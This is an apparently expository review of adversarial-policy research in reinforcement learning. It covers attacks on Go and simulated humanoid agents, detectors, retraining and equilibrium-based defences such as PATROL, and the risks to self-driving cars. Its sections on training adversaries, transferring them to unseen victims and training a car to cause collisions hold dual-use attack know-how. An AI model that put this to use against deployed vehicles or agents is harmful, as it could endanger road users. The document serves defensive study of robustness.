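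*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* provides a better example of how to test a cause. One of its adversaries seems to win by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while the adversary is ahead. In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. When the researchers added a hard-coded rule against this kind of passing, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games, so passing clearly caused KataGo's earlier losses. The researchers conjecture that KataGo misjudged the positions because they were unlike those in its self-play training, but adding the rule doesn't test this conjecture.

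### Detecting an adversary from activations

Even if unusual activations don't cause the losses, a victim could still use them to detect that it is under attack. Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours*, trained classifiers to tell the Berkeley adversaries from normal goalies in Kick and Defend. They used 4,500 games against each type of goalie and tried both the kickers' observations and the same kind of 128 activations as inputs.

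The best classifier using activations from a single timestep was right only 71 per cent of the time, while an LSTM using the whole sequence reached 98 per cent. Most of the information therefore seems to be in how the activations change over time, which the Gaussian mixture model ignores because it scores each timestep separately. But the data came from three kickers with different networks, so part of the LSTM's advantage may be that a whole sequence makes it easier to identify the kicker.

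Caulfield Curley and colleagues also made a t-SNE plot, and theirs shows considerable overlap between the adversarial and normal activations. When they added a random goalie, the activation classifier easily separated it from the normal goalies but was only 68 per cent accurate at telling it from the adversaries. That fits the earlier finding that random and adversarial opponents get similar likelihood scores.

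They then built a kicker that masks the goalie's position once the classifier flags an adversary. The classifier usually recognized an adversary about a third of the way through a game, early enough to help. Across nine pairings of kickers and adversaries, the kickers' average win rate rose from 55 to 72 per cent. However, the lowest win rate among the undefended kickers was 25 per cent, whereas the median kicker in the original experiments won at most 7 per cent against its adversary. Some of the difference comes from pairing kickers with adversaries trained against other kickers, but the two setups must also differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain. The defence might work less well against a more effective attack.

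False alarms would be a problem if adversaries were rare. The classifier built into the kicker detected 92 per cent of adversaries from activations and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of normal goalies. If one goalie in a thousand were an adversary, only about 3 per cent of alarms would be genuine. An attacker could also train the adversary to avoid detection. Caulfield Curley and colleagues suggest doing this by penalizing the adversary whenever a classifier recognizes it.

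Newer detectors mostly deal with related problems. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for backdoors, weaknesses an attacker plants during training and later triggers with particular moves. The detector learns what the agent's states and actions look like in clean games, then flags timesteps where its uncertainty is high. Across attacks triggered by an opposing agent, it gave a random attacked timestep a higher score than a random clean one about 86 per cent of the time. Guo and Huang prove that its uncertainty about normal play falls to zero with enough data, but the proof assumes the new play comes from the same distribution as that data. A normal opponent with an unfamiliar style could break this assumption, as the other normal wrestlers did in Sumo Humans.

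In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025), each agent in a cooperative team predicts its teammates' actions and raises an alarm when its prediction errors accumulate. By the same measure, the detector scored over 0.95 out of 1 against the most damaging attacks in every tested environment. It relies on earlier observations of each teammate's normal behavior, and a victim facing an unfamiliar opponent has no such observations.

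A detector's success also depends on the kind of change it has to find. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes states that an agent rarely met in training from changes in how the environment responds to its actions. A new opponent can cause both, because the opponent is part of the victim's environment. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. Several detected altered observations well, but changes in how the lander responded to its controls were much harder to detect. A detector that easily catches an adversary writhing on the floor might therefore miss one that looks fairly normal but reacts oddly.

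### The number of dimensions

Research on image classifiers suggests that they become easier to fool as their inputs get larger. Gleave and colleagues proposed that, similarly, a game-playing agent is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of its observation. They compared the two versions of Sumo, in which a humanoid adversary controls 24 entries of the victim's observation and an ant controls 15. The attack did far worse with ants.

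A simple model shows why the number of entries could matter. Suppose a victim's action depends on a weighted sum of n entries, each with weight 1 or −1, and an opponent can shift each entry by up to δ in either direction. An adversary that chooses every shift to push the sum the same way can change it by nδ, whereas shifts of δ in random directions typically change it by only about δ√n.

| Entries controlled | Adversary's effect | Typical random effect |
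|---|---|---|
| 15 (ant) | 15δ | 3.9δ |
| 24 (humanoid) | 24δ | 4.9δ |

This also shows how a random opponent can look as strange as an adversary but do little harm. In this model, though, an ant would have more than 60 per cent of a humanoid's effect, so the number of entries alone wouldn't explain why the attack fails almost completely. The real case is more complicated, since joints limit one another's movements and the victim's network isn't linear.

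Safe RL Team suggest instead that more dimensions allow many more states that the victim never visited in training. That is true, but even an ant has too many possible states for a victim to visit them all. If each of the ant's 15 dimensions could take ten values, there would be 10¹⁵ combinations, over 700,000 times the number of timesteps any victim trained for.

The comparison between ants and humanoids also changes much more than the number of entries.

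| What else differs | How it could affect the attack | How to keep it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A confused humanoid falls, while a confused ant can stay up | Use one type of body |
| Ties | An ant that disrupts its opponent without toppling it gets no credit | Use a game without ties |
| Tuning | Gleave and colleagues tuned the attack on Sumo Humans but not on Sumo Ants | Tune equally for every version |
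| The victims' skill | The ants may have learned a strategy closer to equilibrium | Train several victims for each version and match their results against normal opponents |

The other humanoid games suggest how much these differences matter. The adversary controls 24 entries in all three, but its win rate is 39 percentage points higher than the normal opponent's in You Shall Not Pass, 13 points higher against the median kicker, and 8 points lower against the median sumo wrestler. The simulated Pong game that Wu and colleagues attacked may be a counterexample, because plain PPO won about 90 per cent of games there even though the whole observation has only 13 entries. Without a masking test, though, it is hard to tell how many of those wins came from confusing the victim rather than from playing well.

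You Shall Not Pass would suit a cleaner experiment because it has no ties and the attack works there. Researchers could train several groups of runners from scratch, with each group seeing a different number of entries of the blocker's pose, say 6, 12, 18 or 24, and then give the adversary the same amount of training against each runner. Hiding entries from the existing runner wouldn't be enough, since the missing information would be unfamiliar to its network. A second version could leave all 24 entries visible but lock some of the adversary's joints. If hiding entries made the runner harder to beat but locking joints didn't, the size of the input would matter more than how much of it the adversary can change.

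### Why self-play leaves these weaknesses

Self-play gives a victim extensive practice, but only against a narrow range of opponents. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) calls self-play the fundamental reason that adversarial policies exist. In theory, training can stop at a local equilibrium, where only a large change of policy could help either player.

An invented game shows how this happens. Let x, from 0 to 3, be how strangely the blocker moves, and let y, from 0 to 1, be how much of its ability the runner devotes to coping with strange blockers. The blocker's score, which the runner tries to keep low, is

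$$U(x,y)=-x^2+(1-y)\frac{x^4}{4}+y^2$$

Suppose self-play has reached x = 0 and y = 0. A small increase in x lowers the blocker's score, because slightly odd movements only make it clumsier. A small increase in y raises the blocker's score, because the runner is preparing for something that never happens. Neither player therefore changes, and the score stays at 0.

Now fix the runner at y = 0 and train a new blocker. The slope of its score is

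$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial x}=x^3-2x$$

which is negative for x between 0 and √2 (about 1.41) and positive above that. A blocker that starts below 1.41 and improves in small steps drifts back to normal play. One that starts above 1.41 becomes stranger and stranger until it reaches x = 3, where it scores 11.25. The runner could have prevented this with y = 1, which limits any blocker to a score of 1, but nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so.

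A local equilibrium like this could explain why the Berkeley group had no success with attackers that started as normal opponents, although PPO can also get stuck for other reasons. It would also explain why good results against familiar opponents are such a poor guide to the worst case. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), about an agent for competitive Pokémon battles, compares two ways of choosing moves, only one of which tries to approximate an equilibrium. They performed about equally well against fixed opponents, but their results were 34 percentage points apart against an opponent that knew the agent's strategy and looked for the best reply at each decision. The test used 256 games for each combination, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

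The type of network may also cause the vulnerability. An attack that captures large ring-shaped groups of stones works against several superhuman Go programs, all of which use convolutional networks, which process the board through small local patches. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program of nearly superhuman strength trained with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, was still vulnerable. This makes self-play a more likely cause, but the new program also learned by self-play, so the test can't show whether another training method would have avoided the weakness. In the humanoid experiments, Gleave and colleagues also attacked only victims trained by self-play, which they list as a limitation in a later talk.

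One remedy is to change the agent's training opponent. *Nash-DQN-Exploiter*, an algorithm described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains the main agent against an exploiter that keeps learning the best response to it. The main agent then has to practise the parts of the game it still plays badly, which ordinary self-play may never reach.

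## Retraining the victim and attacking it again

A developer who finds an adversary that beats an agent can retrain the agent against it, and the agent usually learns to beat that adversary. Checking whether the agent has also become harder to attack takes four steps.

1. Retrain the victim. The adversary's policy now stays fixed while the victim learns, either from games against the adversary alone or from a mixture that includes normal opponents.
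2. Play the retrained victim against the old adversary.
3. Play it against normal opponents, and compare the results with those from before retraining.
4. Freeze the retrained victim and train a new adversary against it, with the same settings, training time and number of runs as before.

Three groups retrained the runner from You Shall Not Pass, but only Gleave and colleagues carried out the fourth step. The table gives the runner's win rates, which start at different levels partly because each group used its own adversary.

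| Study | Retraining games | Against the old adversary | Against a normal blocker | Against a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Adversary only | 13% before, about 90% after | Very poor after | At most about 13% |
| Gleave and colleagues | Mixed | 13% before, about 90% after | 52% before, 43% after | At most about 13% |
| Wu and colleagues | Adversary only | About 40% before, over 95% after | 16% after | Not tested |
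| Guo and colleagues | Mixed | 26% before, 93% after | 60% before, 59% after | Not tested |

### Beating the old adversary

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner with the same PPO settings they had used for the adversaries. They searched for better settings, but the results were similar. In the mixed version, the program randomly picked the adversary or the normal blocker at the start of each game. Both versions cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent.

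Wu and colleagues used their own attack algorithm for the retraining, so the runner was rewarded for disrupting the adversary's actions as well as for winning. The retrained runner and their retrained Pong player each beat its old adversary in more than 95 per cent of games.

Retraining was a less complete remedy in Kick and Defend. After Guo and colleagues retrained the kicker on a mixture of games, it won or tied 68 per cent of its games against the adversary it had practised against. Before retraining, their kicker had won or tied 94 per cent against the same attack when it couldn't see the goalie. Retraining could in principle have taught the kicker to ignore the goalie, but a kicker that also has to beat normal goalies has a reason to keep watching. Longer retraining might have closed the gap.

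### Forgetting how to play normally

A victim that trains only against the adversary gets no feedback on how it performs against other opponents. PPO makes only small changes to the policy at each update, but these can add up over a long run. Gleave and colleagues report that the runner retrained this way catastrophically forgot how to play against the normal blocker.

Wu and colleagues measured the same effect. Their retrained runner won an average of 16.3 per cent of its games against a regular blocker, with a range of 6 to 25 per cent, while the original runner wins about half. Their retrained Pong player did better, at 41.4 per cent. An operator who released the retrained runner would protect it against a rare kind of opponent but make it lose more often to ordinary ones.

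Wu and colleagues suspected that the choice of retraining games caused the forgetting, and proposed mixing in games against regular opponents. The mixed runner of Gleave and colleagues forgot far less, which supports this. Even so, the normal blocker won 57 per cent of its games against this runner, compared with 48 per cent against the original. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so the difference is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to luck in the games. Another retraining run might still have given a different result.

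Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on features of its opponent that help against a normal blocker but are easy to manipulate. If so, some of the lost skill is the price of no longer reacting to them. The price is worth paying only if adversaries are common enough. Mixed retraining gains the runner about 77 percentage points against the old adversary and costs it 9 against the normal blocker. If a share x of its opponents are copies of the old adversary, it does better overall when

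$$77x>9(1-x)$$

that is, when x is more than about 10 per cent.

Guo and colleagues concluded from their five games that mixed retraining has a negligible effect on normal play. In the four robot games, the victims' win rates against regular opponents changed by between −1 and +7 percentage points. But each win rate comes from only 100 games, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of up to 7 points. Although the runner's measured win rate fell only from 60 to 59 per cent, its true win rate could have fallen by 9 points, the loss that Gleave and colleagues found.

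In StarCraft II, the retrained victim's win rate against a regular opponent rose from 46 to 83 per cent, probably because the victim had not finished learning the game and benefited from the extra practice. A tester can check for this by retraining a second copy of the victim for the same time against normal opponents only. If the copy improves as much against the adversary as the original did, training against the adversary contributed little to the improvement.

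Czempin and Gleave describe another way to limit forgetting, used in Adversarially Robust Control, a method for training driving policies. The method retrains a policy against several adversaries at once but penalizes it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The original behaviour includes the weakness, so too strong a penalty would preserve it.

### New adversaries that trip the runner

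Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on both retrained runners. The new adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, as the first one had, and won at least as often. Retraining had protected the runners against the first adversary but made them no harder for a new one to beat.

The new adversaries win by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary made it fall without touching it. Retraining thus seems to have removed the original confusion, or at least made the runner harder to confuse than to trip. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging and suggested that repeated retraining might protect against a range of adversaries.

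It is debatable how far tripping exploits a flaw in the runner's network, since the blocker's job is to stop the runner and getting under its feet is one way to do that. But a skilled runner would presumably step over or go around a body on the floor, and a motionless opponent almost never beats the original runner. So the new adversaries must position themselves well or move at the right moment. Masking the retrained runner so that it could not see them would help to show how much they also depend on what it sees. If it still lost just as often, tripping alone would be enough to beat it.

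The new adversaries also beat the original runner, even though they never trained against it, so the runner was vulnerable to tripping before it was retrained. It therefore had at least two weaknesses, and the first attack exposed only one, probably the one that was easier to learn to exploit. Fixing a weakness that an attack exposes doesn't show that the agent has no others.

Each new adversary beats the original runner as well as the retrained one it trained against. An attacker who doesn't know whether the developer has installed the retrained runner can therefore expect to win either way by using a new adversary instead of the first, which beats only the original runner.

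### How quickly the attacker catches up

The second attack took no more training than the first, about 8 hours on four processor cores. Retraining the defender takes about as long, so neither side has a clear advantage in computing time.

The 20 million timesteps are only an upper limit on how long the attacker needs to recover. Gleave and colleagues give the win rates of the finished adversaries but no learning curves for the second attack. A new adversary might have overtaken the normal blocker after 2 million timesteps or after 19 million. Retraining the victim may have slowed the attacker considerably without affecting the final win rate, or it may have made no difference.

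The delay matters most to an attacker who has to practise on a live server. Training for 20 million timesteps there would take about 23 days, so a developer who released a newly retrained victim every two weeks might stay ahead of an attacker who started from scratch each time. The developer could lose that lead if the attacker saved enough time by starting from the previous adversary.

Gleave and colleagues also stopped after one round of retraining, so they didn't test their suggestion that repeated retraining helps. Testing it would have meant retraining the runner against the tripping adversaries and attacking it a third time.

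### Adversaries from a different attack

Guo and colleagues tested retrained victims against existing adversaries, which takes less compute than training new ones. For each original victim, they had one adversary trained with plain PPO and one trained with their reward-difference attack. They retrained one copy of the victim against each adversary, then played both copies against both adversaries. The table shows the share of games the retrained victims won or tied.

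| Game | Retrained on reward difference: against reward difference | Against plain PPO | Retrained on plain PPO: against reward difference | Against plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 66% | 35% | 73% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 93% | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Sumo Humans | 90% | 82% | 71% | 80% |
| Sumo Ants | 98% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| StarCraft II | 89% | 99% | 4% | 87% |

In StarCraft II, retraining the victim against the weaker adversary barely helped it against the stronger one. The share of games it won or tied against the stronger adversary rose only from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. However, the victim retrained against the stronger adversary hardly ever lost to the weaker one.

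In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, the runner retrained against the plain PPO adversary won 86 per cent of its games against the other adversary, up from 26 per cent before retraining. Protection seems to carry over when two adversaries exploit the same weakness. The masking tests showed that both attacks on the runner work almost entirely through what it sees, so a runner that has stopped reacting to one contorted body will probably cope with another. In StarCraft II, however, the weaker adversary relied on the victim's reactions, while the stronger one beat even a blinded victim in most games.

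Guo and colleagues sensibly recommend retraining against the strongest adversary available, but their results don't show that the retrained victim would survive a new attack. Both adversaries in each game had trained against the original victim and had no chance to adapt to the retrained one. Czempin and Gleave make this criticism directly. It matters because the runner also looked well protected until the second attack produced the tripping adversaries.

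### Why repeated retraining may not settle

If one round of retraining leaves the victim open to a new adversary, the natural next step is to keep retraining it against each new one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *PATROL* that this does not guarantee progress. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on the action-change and reward-difference attacks of 2021.

Their argument uses matching pennies. In the earlier example, the adversary wants the coins to match and the victim shows heads 60 per cent of the time. From there, the two sides take turns learning the best response to each other's latest policy.

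| Stage | Victim | New adversary | Adversary's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original victim | Heads 60% of the time | Always heads | 0.2 |
| After one retraining | Always tails | Always tails | 1 |
| After two | Always heads | Always heads | 1 |
| After three | Always tails | Always tails | 1 |

The players keep switching forever, and the victim gets worse. Its exploitability is 0.2 before the first retraining and stays at 1, the maximum, from then on.

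After the first retraining, the victim loses every round to a new adversary, but only a test against such an adversary reveals this. By the usual tests, the second and third steps of the procedure, the retraining was a complete success, because the victim wins every round against the old adversary, which always shows heads, and still scores 0 on average against a normal opponent that shows heads half the time. Retraining on a mixture of games against both wouldn't fix this. Every strategy scores 0 against the normal opponent, so the best response to the mixture is still to show tails every time.

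The example is extreme because each player jumps to a pure best response. A neural network trained with PPO changes more gradually and may keep some of what it learned earlier. Guo and colleagues therefore ran ten rounds of retraining on You Shall Not Pass, Pong, StarCraft II and an invented mathematical game. The policies didn't settle on a fixed pair in any of the four games.

A victim could slowly become more robust, with its worst possible result improving, even if it never settled and the advantage kept swinging back and forth. To check this, a tester would have to save the victim from each round and give a fresh adversary the same amount of training against each saved copy.

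### Practising against many opponents

Retraining against a single adversary may only move the victim from one local equilibrium to another, where it no longer loses to that adversary but has not been trained to resist a different one. Czempin and Gleave tried to prevent this by training an agent against many opponents from the beginning. Their method, population-based reinforcement learning, alternates between training each of n opponents against the current agent and training the agent against all of them.

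The opponents have the same type of network and the same goal, and differ only in their random seeds. They keep learning, so each acts somewhat like a new attacker every time the agent changes. Czempin and Gleave reasoned that a later adversary, which learns similarly, will probably resemble one of the opponents the agent has already played. That reasoning is weaker for an attacker with a different objective or an exploration bonus, which may find strategies that none of the opponents would.

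The method is expensive because each opponent trains for as many timesteps as the agent itself. If the agent trains for T timesteps, the total is

$$(n+1)\,T$$

In Laser Tag, they tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80. With T at 25 million, the smallest population needs 525 million timesteps in total and the largest just over 2 billion. The opponents can train in parallel, which takes less time but the same amount of computation.

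They then attacked the finished agents with new adversaries. In Laser Tag, the adversaries needed more timesteps to start outscoring these agents than to start outscoring agents trained by self-play. The delay tended to grow with the population, although the results were noisy. The defence slowed the attack, but a new adversary could still beat these agents.

Measuring robustness in attacker timesteps makes it possible to compare how much each side has to train. In Laser Tag, a defender with 80 opponents trains for about 2 billion timesteps to raise the number an attacker needs from an average of less than 15 million. This may still be a good trade-off for a developer, who trains the defender once, if many attackers each have to train their own adversary, but it is a poor one if a single attacker can publish a working adversary for everyone to use.

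The defence needed far fewer opponents in Simple Push. The attack had worked there when the adversary was the player who knew which landmark was the target and could mislead the victim with its movements and messages. In that role, the adversary earned almost twice as much reward as a self-play agent. Against agents trained with a population of opponents, the adversaries did no better than the self-play agent. Two opponents were enough, and adding more brought no significant improvement.

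Both games are far simpler than the humanoid contests, so it is hard to say how many opponents the runner would need. At 680 million timesteps each, the low end of what OpenAI's agents received, 20 opponents would bring the total to more than 14 billion.

### Training towards an equilibrium

The algorithm presented in *PATROL*, which has the same name, aims directly for a Nash equilibrium. If stars mark the equilibrium policies and V is the victim's expected reward, then in a zero-sum game

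$$V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha^*)\ \le\ V(\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha^*)\ \le\ V(\pi_\nu^*,\pi_\alpha)$$

for every possible policy of either player. The right-hand inequality is the protection: whatever the adversary does, the victim gets at least the reward in the middle. The left-hand one means that the victim can't expect more than this against the equilibrium adversary, so no other policy offers a better guarantee.

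PATROL trains K pairs of policies. In each round, it finds which of the K opponents on the other side is strongest against each policy, then uses PPO to improve the policy against that opponent. At the end, it plays all the candidates against one another and keeps the strongest on each side. Each policy therefore trains against one selected opponent per round, whereas Czempin and Gleave's agent trains against the whole population.

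Guo and colleagues prove that the result converges to an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy. The size of ε depends on how accurately a neural network estimates the expected reward. To keep the error within ε with probability 1 − p, they need

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{p}$$

games, where C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

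PATROL is described as a provable defence which, according to the abstract, guarantees a minimum performance against arbitrary adversarial policies. The proof holds in the limit, under conditions that a real training run may not meet.

One condition is that K is large enough for the strongest opponent among the candidates to be the strongest opponent possible. The experiments used K = 2. It is easy to see the problem with K = 1, where each policy has only one available opponent. The algorithm measures its progress by the gap

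$$E=V(\pi_\nu^{\text{best}},\pi_\alpha)-V(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha^{\text{best}})$$

in which "best" marks the strongest candidate against the other policy. With a single pair, both terms are the same and E is zero from the start, however bad the policies are. With two pairs, a gap of zero means only that neither side has a better candidate among its two. An attacker isn't limited to those candidates.

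Another condition limits the learning rate to a value proportional to E, so this limit shrinks as training approaches the equilibrium unless the gradients shrink fast enough to compensate. The learning rate was 0.0001 in most games, and the paper doesn't report any check that this met the condition.

One of the paper's own test games suggests that the difference between the proof and the practice is real. Besides matching pennies, Guo and colleagues tested PATROL on six games in which one player chooses x to make a function small and the other chooses y to make it large. They report that it found the equilibrium in all of them, while self-play and fictitious play often failed. In one game, the function is

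$$f(x,y)=x^3-9x^2-2x^3y^2$$

with x and y both between −50 and 50, and the paper gives the equilibrium as x = 6, y = 0. There f equals −108, and small changes don't help either player. But if the first player moves to x = −50, f falls to −147,500. If the formula and the range are printed correctly, PATROL converged to a local equilibrium, which is the very problem that makes self-play agents vulnerable.

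### PATROL under new attacks

In their larger experiments, Guo and colleagues trained PATROL and self-play agents for six games: the four MuJoCo games, Pong and StarCraft II. They then trained new adversaries against each agent, using plain PPO and the attack that rewards changes in the victim's actions. They attacked both roles in every game, repeated each training process four times and used the same attack settings for all victims.

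The adversaries won less often against PATROL agents than against self-play agents, except in Sumo Ants, where the results were hard to tell apart. Their average win rate against PATROL agents also stayed below that of the opponent the agent had trained with, whereas against self-play agents it was higher. In the videos, adversaries trained against PATROL agents no longer behave strangely.

This is good evidence that PATROL agents are harder to attack with these methods. Guo and colleagues also say that the results confirm the guarantee, but failed attacks can't confirm it, because they put no upper limit on what a stronger attack could achieve. The agent's own training partner beats it more often than the adversaries do, so the attacks fell short of a best response.

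Even if the guarantee held perfectly, it might be weak. In You Shall Not Pass, one of the two PATROL players wins only 24 per cent of its games against its partner. If the pair were at equilibrium, that player would be guaranteed to win about a quarter of its games against any opponent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed win rate varies from game to game and that they can't ensure it exceeds any particular level.

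Another test of PATROL added intermediate rewards to You Shall Not Pass, so that the game was no longer zero-sum, and used the reward-difference attack from 2021. The adversary won 71 per cent of its games against the PATROL player in one role, compared with 77 per cent against the self-play agent in that role. With the roles swapped, it won 23 per cent against PATROL and 29 per cent against self-play. The defence lowered the adversary's win rate by six percentage points in both cases, but someone who saw only the 71 per cent might think that it had failed.

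PATROL doesn't seem to make agents worse at normal play. In all five games where previously released agents were available for comparison, those agents won least often against PATROL, although its lead over ordinary self-play in Sumo Ants was only a percentage point. Training took moderately longer than self-play, at 41.5 hours instead of 24 in You Shall Not Pass and 30 instead of 18 in Sumo Humans.

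Increasing K, the number of pairs, from 1 to 2 raised one player's win rate against a self-play opponent from 33 to 42 per cent, but increasing it to 3 raised the win rate only to 44. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that two pairs are enough. But the comparison measures how well the agents play, and a larger K is supposed to protect them against opponents they haven't met. Attacking the agents trained with one, two and three pairs would be a more relevant test.

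### A fast adversary and a slow victim

PATROL looks for a pair of policies that can't exploit each other, but a developer doesn't need the adversary's policy to be robust. Liu and colleagues point this out and define exploitability for the victim alone. For an attacker with budget b, it is

$$\operatorname{Expl}(\pi_\nu)=-\min_{\tilde\pi_\alpha}V\big(\pi_\nu,\,(1-b)\hat\pi_\alpha+b\tilde\pi_\alpha\big)$$

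where the hat marks the original policy and the tilde the attacker's. The minimum is the victim's reward under the worst attack, so a lower exploitability means a more robust victim. The measure depends on b, so a victim trained for an attacker with little control has no guarantee against one with full control.

Nobody can calculate the worst attack directly for a complicated game. Liu and colleagues use adversarial training, in which both players learn, but they make the adversary learn much faster than the victim. The adversary then stays close to the worst attack on the current victim, and each small change to the victim improves it against roughly that attack.

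Matching pennies shows why the speeds matter. Suppose the victim again starts by showing heads 60 per cent of the time, but now it changes by only 1 percentage point at a time, while the adversary finds its best response immediately. The adversary shows heads, so the victim gradually shows heads less often. Once the victim drops below 50 per cent, the adversary switches to tails and the victim starts to move back. The victim then stays within a point of 50 per cent, where its exploitability is at most 0.02, compared with 1 after repeated retraining with full best responses. The adversary never settles, but that doesn't matter, because the developer will deploy only the victim.

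Liu and colleagues prove that their version of this training converges to the globally most robust policy in a polynomial number of steps. They report that in Kuhn poker and RoboSumo it was more stable and produced less exploitable victims than self-play, fictitious play or adversarial training at a single speed.

The method depends on an adversary that keeps finding attacks close to the most damaging one possible. This is trivial in a coin game. In a humanoid game, the adversary must learn through the same kind of search that often misses weaknesses, and a victim that trains against a poor adversary learns to resist only the attacks that adversary can find.

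## Opponents in the physical world as a threat to deployed agents

In the simulated games, the attacker has an exact copy of the victim, can restart the match at will and can lose thousands of times without consequence. An attacker who faces a deployed robot or vehicle has few of these advantages. For an adversarial policy to work there, the victim's weights must stay the same long enough, and the attacker needs many practice games or a good copy of the victim. The adversary's body must also strongly influence what the victim observes, the movements that win must be physically possible, and the attack must be worth carrying out.

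### A hostile driver or pedestrian

Self-driving cars probably come close to having fixed weights because, as Peng and colleagues argue, developers can't retrain and retest a driving system quickly. Cars of the same model presumably run the same network, so an attacker who found a weakness in one could use it against the whole fleet until the next update. Switching between policies may not help much. Guo and colleagues built a kicker that picked one of two self-play policies at random before each game, and their adversary still learned to beat it about 80 per cent of the time.

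Training the attack is a much bigger obstacle. At ten decisions a second, the 20 million timesteps of the Berkeley attack would require about 67,000 encounters of 30 seconds each with a real car, many ending in a crash. The attacker therefore needs a simulator and a copy of the driving system. The manufacturer has both, but an outsider would have to steal the network, extract it from a car or train an imitation.

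An imitation trained on recordings of ordinary traffic would be least reliable in the strange situations that the attacker wants to explore. Bui and colleagues similarly criticize attacks that learn only from past games with the victim, but their own imitator needs extra games.

It is less clear how much of the car's input the attacker must control. Gleave points out that other drivers can't add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. If a camera sees 90 degrees across and 60 degrees from top to bottom, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide takes up about 0.1 per cent of the picture at 20 metres and 1.5 per cent at 5 metres. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker's pose makes up 6 per cent of the runner's observation.

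But the share of the input that an object takes up is a poor guide to how much it affects the agent. A building can fill half the picture and hardly affect what a car does, while a few pixels showing a pedestrian are meant to affect it strongly. A driving system may also reduce those pixels to a position, a speed and a predicted path. The pedestrian could then affect the car by stepping forward or back, but might not affect it by twisting an arm.

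The attacker's movements are also more restricted than a simulated blocker's. A driver can only steer, brake and accelerate. A pedestrian can adopt many poses but risks injury, and a trick that depends on exact timing may fail if the pedestrian moves a fraction of a second late.

Even if an adversarial policy works, it may not be worth training. Someone who wants to stop a self-driving car can stand in front of it, and a driver who wants to cause a crash can swerve into its lane. Training an adversary makes sense only for goals that these crude methods can't achieve, such as making a car crash without touching it. Peng and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to make a particular brand's cars crash to gain a commercial advantage. That attacker would need many crashes that looked like the victims' own fault, but the victims' cameras might show the same few cars nearby each time.

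### Victims the adversary never trained against

An attacker without a copy of the victim could train an adversary against a similar agent and hope that it also works on the victim. Guo and colleagues tested this in their five games. They played the strongest of six adversaries for 100 matches against another agent that it had never played. The table shows how often the adversary won or tied.

| Game | Reward difference: own victim | Another agent | Plain PPO: own victim | Another agent |
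|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 91% | 70% | 83% | 60% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 89% | 60% | 84% | 64% |
| Sumo Humans | 94% | 82% | 93% | 74% |
| Sumo Ants | 89% | 88% | 61% | 45% |
| StarCraft II | 98% | 92% | 64% | 58% |

Each figure comes from 100 games, so the drops of 12 points or more are probably real, but the 6-point drops in StarCraft II could be chance. The loophole in Sumo Ants works almost as well against a new opponent, while attacks that confuse one particular network weaken the most.

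The remaining success rates look high, but the table has no column for a normal opponent. In another of the paper's tests, a regular goalie avoided losing in 88 per cent of its games against the original kicker. The adversarial goalie's 70 per cent against a different kicker may therefore be worse than a regular goalie would manage. The evidence is better in You Shall Not Pass, where a regular blocker beat the original runner in only 40 per cent of games. (It is unclear where the second runner came from. Guo and colleagues say they used a released agent, but Gleave and colleagues list only one runner in OpenAI's release.)

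A second test more closely resembles an attack by someone who has only a poor copy of the victim. Guo and colleagues trained weaker victims by cutting self-play short, so that they won only 18 per cent of their games against the well-trained ones. They trained adversaries against the weak victims and tested them on the strong ones. The blocker won 93 per cent of its games against the weak runner and 77 per cent against the strong one, about the same as the 74 per cent won by a blocker trained directly against the strong runner. The goalie's win rate fell from 88 per cent against the weak victim to 70 per cent against the strong one, compared with 86 per cent for a goalie trained directly against the strong victim. A copy can evidently play much worse than the victim and still share enough of its weaknesses to be useful for training an adversary.

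Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these agents differed only in their training settings and starting conditions. Two companies' driving systems would also differ in their sensors, networks and training data. Huang and colleagues found that attacks that alter the victim's inputs transferred less well when the victim had learned with a different algorithm. The same may be true of adversarial policies.

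*SUB-PLAY* makes a more extreme comparison, in a game where the victims try to catch the adversary. Its adversaries still worked when the limits on what they could observe changed moderately. Against victims that followed hand-written rules instead of a learned policy, the adversaries collided with the victims less often, but the victims' catch rate didn't fall.

### A car trained to cause collisions

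In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) trained a car to crash into other cars, a year before the Berkeley paper appeared. They wanted to compare collision-avoidance systems under the worst conditions, not to show that a capable agent could lose to an opponent that plays badly.

The experiment ran in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with several of the simulator's own drivers also on the track. One victim had learned to drive through deep reinforcement learning. The other, Olethros, plans its movements using a model of how the car will respond. The adversary trained with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous controls such as steering and braking. Its reward at each timestep was

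$$R_t=200\,c_t-d_t$$

where c is 1 if the two cars collide and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance between them. The adversary therefore gets useful feedback before its first crash, because moving closer always improves its reward. These are the averages over 100 runs:

| Measure | Planning driver | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes until training converged | 470 | 890 |
| Adversary's best return | 13,900 | 15,400 |
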